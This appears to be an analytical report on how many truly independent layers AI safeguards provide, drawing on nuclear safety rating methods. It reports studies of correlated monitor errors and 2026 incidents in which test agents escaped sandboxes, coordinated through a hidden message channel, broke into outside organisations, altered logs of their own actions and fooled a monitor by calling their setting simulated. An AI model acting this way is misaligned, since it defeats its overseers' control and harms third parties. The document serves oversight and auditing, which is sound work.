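*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and how 71 models answered another set of 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Wrong answers chosen at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

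Models from the same company matched more often, by about seven percentage points in the first set and two in the second. Accurate models also matched more often than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying a monitor from a competitor would therefore remove only part of the overlap.

However, an assessor counting layers needs to know how often the second filter misses an attack that the first has missed. Kim and colleagues' main measure does not give this rate, because it starts from questions that both models have already got wrong. Checking whether two filters made the same mistake does not help either, because a filter can only block something or let it through, so two filters that both miss an attack have always made the same mistake.

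Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

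Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not explain much of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues tested the models only on multiple-choice questions, and they did not establish a cause.

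In one experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain the preference. A monitor may therefore be too lenient towards an agent that resembles it, although the experiment concerned wrong answers rather than dangerous actions.

### How many layers is a second monitor worth?

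Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 were dangerous enough that a safeguard should block them. Yang ran every action through a set of 174 fixed rules, which search the action's text for known patterns, and through four language models acting as judges. Because every safeguard checked every action, Yang could directly count how often safeguards failed on the same action.

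| Pair | Miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured | Worth in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The last column comes from a formula that turns joint failures back into a count:

*layers = log(chance that all miss) / log(typical miss rate)*

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the individual rates. Independent safeguards get a score equal to their number, so two judges that scored 2 would count as two layers, but these two scored 1.3. When the first judge missed an action, the second also missed it 49% of the time, so the second judge added about as much protection as an independent safeguard with a 50% miss rate.

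The judges sometimes referred an action to a person instead of deciding. When Yang counted those referrals as misses, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth about 1.65. The rules combined with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. When Yang had a reliable record of which model had answered, judges from different companies did no better than judges from the same company.

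These layer counts use the safeguards' own quality as the unit, and that quality is well below the nuclear event scale's standard of one failure in 100. By that standard, the two judges together count as about 0.6 of a layer, and the rules plus one judge count as just under one layer.

Tests of language models on other tasks show a similar overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if one judge errs in 8% of cases, a second, equally accurate judge also errs in about 60% of those cases. Yang's formula counts the pair as about 1.2 layers.

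Adding many more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong on the same question, but this happened on 51 questions. Fewer than three independent models of the same quality would have done as well as these nine.

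It is unclear how much of this overlap comes from shared difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each question and found that it explained only about 7% of the lost accuracy. Yang measured it by how many other safeguards failed and found that it accounted for 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses. The results may differ partly because questions that are hard for people are not always hard for models. An auditor can lower the count without settling this, because the safeguards fail together whatever the cause.

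### What could make several safeguards fail at once?

#### A common base model or training data

Two monitors built on the same base model can share flaws, like two alarms from the same production line. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, the correlation between AI judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Together, the 21 combinations of model and prompt provided about as much information as 2.6 independent votes.

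The effect of a shared family is less consistent in other tests. On one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, smaller models from the same family shared no more errors than models from different families, but on another they shared clearly more. Companies also train their models on much of the same public text and by similar methods, which would explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes, though none of these studies proves it.

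An auditor should treat two prompts given to one model as one layer. Two different models may deserve slightly more credit, but a developer should have to show joint test results before counting them as two. OpenAI's decision to train Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers removes one shared cause of failure, but others would remain if both were trained on similar examples.

#### Shared infrastructure, credentials and evidence

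Safeguards that work by different methods can run on the same computers. If one administrator's login can open the sandbox and switch off the monitor, an agent that steals that login can defeat both. As in the beta-factor model, adding more safeguards under the same login would not help. An auditor can look for such links by listing who can change each safeguard, where it runs and how its alerts reach a person. Little public data appears to exist on how often AI developers' safeguards are connected in this way.

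Safeguards can also fail together because they share a supplier. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of questions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each reply. A developer that paid for two different monitors could unknowingly get the same model for both.

Monitors can also depend on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that false evidence fooled only the monitors that read it, and recommends counting the independent sources behind an approval rather than the monitors that approve. Three monitors that read the same document would count as one, like the tank alarm and cutoff that share a float.

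#### One team or contractor

If one team writes the usage policy, the training examples for the classifier and the tests of both, a threat the team overlooks will be missing from all three. Using separate teams reduces this risk but does not remove it, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. Similarly, if one contractor labels the training data for several safeguards, a misreading of the instructions would affect all of them.

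Yang's results show why the tests need a separate author too. The fixed rules and all three sets of actions came from the same project. When Yang tried 558 risky commands collected by another team, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On these commands, the rules and the judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. The new commands may have been harder, so this does not prove that shared authorship made the earlier results look better. Still, an auditor should not accept a claim of independence that rests only on the developer's own test cases.

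#### A jump in capability

Replacing a model with a more capable one can weaken several safeguards at once. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, which weakens any monitor that relies on reading it. Astra could also break through some of OpenAI's sandbox components. Monitoring and containment work differently, but both have to hold against the same model, and the skills that help it escape a sandbox may also help it avoid detection.

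A large jump in capability can also disrupt training when an existing model supervises its successor, because the supervisor may be unable to judge the successor's work. This is why Dung and Mai list sudden progress as a weakness of two of the three cheap techniques. They think the third, human ratings, would fail once a model's work became too advanced for people to assess.

Greater capability does not weaken every safeguard. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused dangerous requests more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol and misbehaved less often. Raters should therefore check whether each safeguard has become stronger or weaker, and count the layers again for each new model.

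### Which safeguards fail for different reasons?

The strongest argument for counting more than one layer is that some safeguards do not depend on a model's judgement. A blocked network connection stops an agent whether it is malicious, confused or following instructions planted in a web page. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot get around that restriction by persuasion. Human approval can also be separate from the model's training if software enforces it.

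Yang's fixed rules are the clearest measured example. In the main test, their misses showed no detectable correlation with any judge's misses. Zanolini similarly found that adding a rule engine, which compares recorded facts and is unaffected by persuasion, made up for a weakness shared by a group of language models.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Yang tested whether the rules and judges were independent to within a set margin but could not establish that they were, mostly because there were too few joint misses to be sure. The data are therefore compatible with moderate dependence. The rules were also poor at catching anything their writers had not anticipated. On actions involving cloud services, which the rules did not cover, they missed 53% of the dangerous cases, and even an independent layer with that miss rate only about halves the risk.

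Improving one safeguard may not improve the overall protection. Yang added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A developer could therefore truthfully report a better safeguard when the overall protection hadn't changed.

Developers can also choose models that differ more. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of the leading commercial models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, openly available ones. The smaller models were wrong about a third of the time. At that correlation, when one of the three leading judges erred, a smaller model would also err about 45% of the time, compared with about 60% for another leading judge. The smaller model would therefore be the better second check, though it would also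 raise many more false alarms.

Human approval is harder to assess because it depends on what the reviewer reads and whether anyone is there to respond. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary can be misled by the same false statement that fooled the monitor. In Yang's test, one judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if every referral led to a block, but 9.8% if nobody acted on the referrals. Before crediting such a monitor, an auditor should confirm that somebody acts on its referrals.

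On this evidence, a cautious auditor could count all language-model monitors as one layer, and containment as another if it has separate credentials. Human approval might be a third if the software enforces it and the reviewer has independent information. The developer could earn a higher count by testing the safeguards together.

### What changes when someone is trying to get through?

The measurements so far mostly cover ordinary test cases, which are not what an attacker sends. An attacker may also keep trying until an attack works. Yang's test included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warns that a result close to two layers does not show how well the safeguards would stop an attack aimed at the cases both miss.

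In the earlier example of shared difficulty, each layer failed on 1% of demands overall but on half of the hardest ones. Someone who can find those hard cases would therefore get past any given layer half the time.

| Layers | Chance of passing all, if independent | Chance of passing all with a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 8 |
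| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 16 |

Each layer now halves an attacker's chance of success instead of cutting it by a factor of 100. It therefore counts as about 0.15 of a standard layer on the event scale, so a developer would need seven to match one standard layer. With three layers, an attacker who could try hard cases repeatedly would get through after about eight attempts on average.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around small open models and found that they were not independent. More attacks got through than expected from measuring each safeguard separately.

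The attacker still has to find the hard cases, and developers can slow that search with account bans and limits on repeated requests. The attacker also learns less from each failure if a refusal does not reveal which safeguard caused it. These measures help keep the odds closer to those in the middle column of the table.

Diversity between layers also becomes more valuable. Suppose the second layer has different hard cases and fails on only 0.5% of the cases that are hard for the first. An attacker who has learned to beat the first layer half the time will then get past both on 0.25% of attempts, compared with 25% if both layers had the same hard cases.

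The attacker can also be an AI agent. An agent that tries one route after another towards its goal is searching for a gap in the safeguards, even if it doesn't intend to cause harm.

### How do other industries rate gaps that an attacker could use?

LOPA does not easily accommodate deliberate acts. Its formula starts with the number of initiating events per year, which a company cannot estimate from equipment records when someone chooses the time and target. An attacker may also disable a safeguard first, so the initiating event and the failure of a layer are no longer separate. The closest CCPS criterion, access security, helps keep a layer working but gives no estimate of how often someone will attack it. The nuclear event scale excludes malicious acts.

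For American nuclear security inspections, a draft of the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* replaces the probability of an accident with "exploitability", meaning how likely it is that an adversary could discover a deficiency and use it. The NRC's stated reason is that probabilities are difficult to assign in security.

When a finding involves a tunnel or pipe that could let somebody enter undetected, the inspectors count the barriers and detection systems that the intruder would still have to defeat. They count from the outer entrance to a full set of equipment whose loss would probably damage the fuel.

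| Barriers or detection systems left | Opening into the outer protected area | Opening into the inner vital area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Green | White |
| 1 | White | White |
| 0 | Yellow | Yellow |

A steel door with an alarm attached counts as one barrier, because the two are in the same place. A barrier gets credit only if it both appears in the plant's security plan or procedures and has security staff who check or monitor it. Both rules would suit AI. Without the first, a classifier and the monitor that reads its output might count as two safeguards.

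The inspectors rate many other security findings by combining how exploitable a weakness is with its effect on the plant's defences. Exploitability has three levels. A weakness that anyone could discover from public information is at the highest level, and one that appears only in protected documents is at the lowest. An AI auditor could similarly distinguish a jailbreak posted on a public forum from one that requires knowledge of a classifier's internal settings.

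Some of the draft's rules seem too lenient for a plant facing a determined attacker. If a deficiency meets several criteria for exploitability, the inspector averages the levels. A flaw in the plant's procedures that anyone could spot therefore drops from the highest level to the middle one if it has existed for less than 30 days, although an attacker might need only an afternoon to exploit it. Inspectors also aren't allowed to combine several deficiencies into one more serious finding, even though an intruder who found an open tunnel and a broken alarm would use both.

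## How would a layer count rate real AI findings?

Suppose an auditor discovers that a software release accidentally turned off a developer's output classifier on one access route for nine days. The classifier checks a model's answers before users see them. The model can give serious help with biological weapons, so the worst physically possible outcome is an outbreak that kills a great many people.

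The developer says it has five safeguards against this kind of misuse. Without the output classifier, it still has the model's refusal training, an input classifier that checks users' requests, account monitoring, and limits that reserve the riskiest capabilities for vetted users. An auditor who accepted this list would count four remaining layers, which is Level 0, the lowest rating, in the top band of the nuclear event scale's table.

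A stricter auditor checks whether each safeguard qualifies as a layer on this route.

| Correction to the count | Layers left | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| The access limits do not cover this route | 3 | 1 |
| Staff review flagged accounts once a week, too late to stop anyone | 2 | 2 |
| The refusals and the input classifier share a base model | 1 | 3 |

An auditor can settle the points about access limits and monitoring from the developer's records. The effect of the shared base model is harder to judge. The developer built the input classifier by retraining the same model that answers the questions, but it tested the refusals and the classifier separately, so it can't say how often the classifier catches a request that has already got past the refusals. The auditor would get Level 2 by assuming that the refusals and the classifier fail independently, or Level 3 by assuming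 that they fail together.

The outage is the same in every row, but its rating ranges from the lowest to the highest available for lost safeguards, depending entirely on which safeguards the auditor accepts as separate layers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The same method can rate the deficiencies behind the AI incidents of 2026. In each case below, the scenario is an agent in a cybersecurity test that reaches the internet and breaks into an outside organisation. The nuclear event scale rates actual harm separately, so the layer count shows only how much worse an incident could have been.

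In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests also lacked the standard instructions that steer customers' agents and the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. All these safeguards were missing for much the same reason: OpenAI treated the tests as internal research.

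That left containment. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service that was connected. They exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet. They also used it to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. One service thus undermined both the network boundary and the separation between agents. About 1,200 agents used the message channel and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

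OpenAI had several earlier warnings. According to its technical report, staff saw an agent using the message channel and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to one of the cybersecurity tests, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. An alert that nobody acts on should not count as a layer. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI took the service offline. It blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out.

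An assessor who counted layers on 6 July would have found only the repaired containment, which the same kind of agent had just defeated. In each band of consequences, the nuclear table gives the highest available rating when one layer or none remains, so the assessor would not have had to decide exactly how bad an attack could get. A list of the safeguards covering the tests would have been enough to show that the tests should not restart, even if the assessor did not understand the message channel.

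None of OpenAI's safeguards appears to have stopped the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not establish why. An alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to stop the tests.

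Hugging Face's defences should not count as a layer for OpenAI. They limited the damage after the agents had broken in, much as off-site emergency response limits the harm from a nuclear accident. OpenAI also had no control over those defences and could not have assumed that every possible victim would be as well prepared.

The actual harm was fairly limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

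### One contractor and several developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. All four happened in test environments built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers.

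Anthropic meant to contain the models by cutting the test machines off from the internet. It had turned off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, and nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. A configuration error left the machines online, so no layers remained. The error also weakened the models' own restraint, because Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

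| Model | What it did | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target | No known safeguard |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The package registry removed it within an hour |
| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
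| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | No known safeguard, although the model tried to abort the task eight times |

The research model's decision to stop is weak evidence that alignment deserves to count as a layer. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the same point, it backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so an assessor who counted alignment as a layer because the model stopped once would be giving it credit for luck.

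In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after further analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The layer count is the same under both explanations, because it depends on which safeguards were in place, not on how the models reasoned. This helps when an assessor has to give a rating within days.

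Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson told ComplexDiscovery that the Meta incident came from the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed.

It is unclear how widespread the fault was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The Record noted that Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been. If Anthropic is right, the fault probably lay in how the companies set up tests together, so correcting one scenario would not be enough.

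Three regulators, each looking at one developer, might have recorded three unrelated findings. A regulator that saw all three findings would recognise a common-cause failure, because the developers' containment depended on the same contractor. Assessors therefore have a reason to record who supplies each safeguard and to share that information.

The tests also show why a record without incidents is weak evidence that a layer exists. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Most models stayed inside the test environment because they had no reason to leave, even when nothing would have stopped them. A developer could have wrongly cited thousands of runs without an escape as proof that the models were contained.

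A search for past failures can miss some. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and missed the records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In the hypothetical audit, the developer could search the nine days of conversations for dangerous answers. Finding none would be evidence against actual harm, but the layer would still have been missing for those nine days.

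Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents independently, with an option to extend. METR's November report on Anthropic was separate from that investigation and covered how AI is speeding up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December, so the account of what failed still comes mainly from the companies involved.

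### How do AI organisations grade severity now?

OpenAI is developing a framework for deciding how urgently staff must respond to a model's misbehaviour. Its triggers include attempts to get past a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both are actions by a model, so a disabled classifier that nobody has exploited would not set off a trigger of this kind.

The OECD runs a monitor that sorts AI events into incidents and hazards. Its automated entry on the Irregular cases, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), bases the label on what resulted from using the models. Anthropic graded its models' behaviour in the first three incidents from green to red, and called the grades subjective.

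None of these approaches counts the remaining safeguards. They can distinguish a reckless agent from a careful one, or a breach from a near miss, but not a fault with three safeguards left from a fault with none. The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A layer count could help companies decide which incidents are the most serious.

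### A repaired rule

The nuclear table needs several additions before an auditor could use it for AI. The rule below combines parts of the methods from other industries. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether its ratings predict harm.

1. Choose one scenario and one access route, and establish the worst harm physically possible.
2. List the safeguards that could stop the scenario alone and in time. Merge any that share a component, base model, login, supplier or source of evidence.
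3. Give no credit for reliability or independence that the developer has not demonstrated. The developer can undo a merger with tests that show how often one safeguard catches what another has missed.
4. Give one layer of credit to a safeguard that fails at most one time in 100, half a layer if it fails at most one time in ten, and nothing if it fails more often. After the first safeguard, use only the demands that got past those already counted. Add up the credits and round down.
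5. Read the rating from the nuclear table.
6. Raise it by one level if the deficiency has a cause that could also disable other layers, unless the count already reflects this. The rating can reach the maximum only if one more failure could lead to the harm.
7. Lower it by one level if the outage was too short for anyone to find and exploit. Measure the outage from the last time somebody confirmed that the safeguard worked.

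The fourth step combines strength and independence in one number. A second safeguard gets no credit if it does very well in its own tests but misses about half of what reaches it, as the second AI judge did in Yang's experiment.

The sixth step covers weaknesses that might spread, like the voltage surge in the nuclear example. A release process that mistakenly turns off one classifier is a similar weakness if it also controls the others.

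The seventh step is stricter than the NRC's treatment of short outages. On the old NRC worksheets, a nine-day fault carried a tenth of the risk of one lasting more than a month. That is reasonable if initiating events occur at random. But an attacker who checks a route for weaknesses every day would find a nine-day gap quickly, and could then send as many requests as the account limits allow. The reduction might be justified for a one-hour gap at night.

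#### The hypothetical finding again

For the disabled output classifier, the rule gives Level 3 unless the developer has better evidence. The refusals and the input classifier together count as at most one layer. They might count as only half a layer, but the rating would be the same because the table treats one layer and none alike. A shared cause can't raise the rating because it is already at the maximum, and nine days is too long to lower it.

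The developer could lower the rating by showing that more of its safeguards work independently. The table assumes that the refusals fail at most one time in 100.

| What the developer can show | Layers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests of each safeguard | 1 | 3 |
| The input classifier misses at most 1% of requests that get past the refusals | 2 | 2 |
| Account monitoring also works without the classifiers, suspends users in time, and misses at most 1% of what gets past both | 3 | 1 |
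| The same, but the faulty release process could also have turned off the other safeguards | 3 | 2 |

The developer and the auditor can both see how much each piece of evidence counts. The developer can also contest a single step, for example by showing that the release process could not have changed the monitoring, without arguing about the chance of an outbreak.

### What would joint testing have to measure?

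A developer that wants credit for several layers has to test them on the same demands. Anthropic did something close to this after its four incidents, when it replayed three of them through safeguards it uses elsewhere but had not applied to the tests.

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Check on each action before it runs | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
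| Monitor that reads records afterwards | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident |

Anthropic expects that the check on individual actions would have prevented harm in the Opus 4.7 case and mostly stopped Mythos 5, but might not have stopped the research model. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. No incident would have passed all three safeguards, and the imperfect safeguards had gaps in different incidents, which is a hopeful sign of diversity.

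Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor's flag rate rose from 1% to about 50%. The monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused, and flagged nothing when given the actions alone. Two copies of the monitor, one with the reasoning and one without, would therefore have caught both incidents. The rule would count the two copies as one layer because they share a base model, but tests like these could justify giving the second copy some credit.

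Three incidents are far too few to support a count of two or three layers. The cyber classifiers' task was also easy, because the instructions openly described an exercise in attacking computers. When Anthropic tested the models' actions without those instructions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns. But these classifiers flag so much legitimate activity in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic does not use them there. A joint test should include only safeguards that the developer could run together.

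Replays of past incidents can also make safeguards look more effective than they are if developers have improved them in response to those incidents. OpenAI claims that its improved monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time, but it had used what it learned from that attack to make the monitor better at recognising such behaviour. METR and Redwood did not check the claim because it was outside the scope of their investigation.

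#### How many tests are enough?

To earn a full layer in the hypothetical case, the input classifier must miss no more than 1% of the requests that get past the refusals. If a tester collects 299 such requests and the classifier catches them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the classifier meets this standard. For half a layer, the classifier must catch all of 29 such requests. These numbers are manageable because the tester uses only requests that have already gotten past the refusals, instead of waiting for the rare ordinary request that gets past both safeguards.

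Collecting the requests takes more work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's refusals failed on 1.8% of severe biology jailbreaks. At that rate, a tester needs about 17,000 jailbreaks to find 299 that succeed, and about 1,600 to find 29. The successful jailbreaks also have to differ from one another, because a tester who rewords one of them 299 times learns mainly whether the classifier detects that jailbreak.

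The testers should then look for requests that beat both safeguards at once, since a real attacker would try to do this. A classifier might catch all 299 jailbreaks written to defeat the refusals and still miss one written to evade the classifier too. The developer should give the testers time to adapt their attacks and report the results of those attacks separately.

#### Testing faults as well as attacks

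Joint tests also have to cover failures inside the company. A tester could turn off the output classifier on a copy of the access route and see whether anyone receives an alert and how quickly they respond. The tester could then withdraw one administrator's access, or stop one service, and record which safeguards stop working. Such an exercise would take far less work than testing thousands of jailbreaks, and in the hypothetical case it would have shown before the release that nobody would notice the missing classifier.

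Testers of safeguards against agents should find out whether an agent can change what a monitor reads. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all small in scale. A monitor that relies on records the agent can alter is less independent of the agent than it looks. Network logs that the agent cannot reach would give the monitor a separate source of evidence.

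### Would nearly everything get the highest rating?

The rule could put most findings about AI at the top of the scale. The Hugging Face breach and the Irregular cases all fall in the bottom row of the nuclear table, where one layer or none remains. The rule would give no credit for the 17.1% failure rate that SecureBio measured for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. If an auditor accepted that figure, almost any deficiency that weakened protection against a biological attack would rate Level 3, even if it made little difference.

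If the safeguards are that weak, a high rating is correct. But if nearly all of an inspectorate's findings are at Level 3, the rule would not help it decide which to pursue first.

Part of the problem is that the count ignores how much protection the deficiency removed. Suppose the output classifier in the hypothetical case shares a base model with the other two safeguards. The route then had at most one layer both before and during the outage. The serious deficiency is the route's design, and the outage made things only somewhat worse. The auditor should record the design as a separate finding at Level 3 and give the outage a lower priority. Otherwise, every small fault on that route would get the maximum rating for a weakness it did not cause.

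An auditor can also split the bottom row. The output classifier's outage left one layer and the Irregular cases left none, so the Irregular cases should come first if the possible harm is similar. Among findings with the same number of layers, the auditor could prioritize those that an outsider could easily find, as the NRC's draft security rules do, or those that affected the most users.

Tests of a model's dangerous abilities need different treatment, because developers have a good reason to run them without classifiers. A strict count would give many of these tests the maximum rating even when nothing went wrong. Nuclear plants deal with a similar problem through authorised limits, and a fault within them normally rates Level 0.

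A developer could set such limits for testing, for example by allowing tests without classifiers only if two independent network barriers are in place and a live monitor can stop the run. OpenAI has moved in this direction. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and it is adding separate network controls for the sandbox and the wider computing cluster. In its technical report, OpenAI calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". The sandbox and cluster controls would count as two layers only if an agent that took over the sandbox could not change the cluster's settings.

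### Could developers add layers that exist only on paper?

A developer could try to improve its rating by splitting one classifier into three stages, or by giving a second name to a monitor that reads the same records. Under the rule, these changes would not raise the rating, because the auditor counts safeguards that share a cause of failure as one and gives no credit without evidence.

Developers could still influence the evidence by choosing test cases that their safeguards handle well, or by trying many combinations and reporting the one with the fewest joint failures. An auditor can limit this by choosing some of the test cases, keeping them secret until the test, and requiring the developer to report every result.

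A greater danger is that developers would neglect measures that don't count as layers, such as alignment training, which can matter a great deal. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. It worried that they made the model lazy, and employees preferred the version without them. Anthropic now believes leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

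Removing the exercises would not have changed the layer count. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so its percentages do not apply to ordinary use, but the difference between the models is large enough to matter. OpenAI also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in its cybersecurity test when they had ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. On the nuclear scale, a hundredfold reduction is worth a whole layer. An auditor should therefore report the measured rate of misbehaviour next to the layer count, and treat a sharp increase as a finding even when every layer is still in place.
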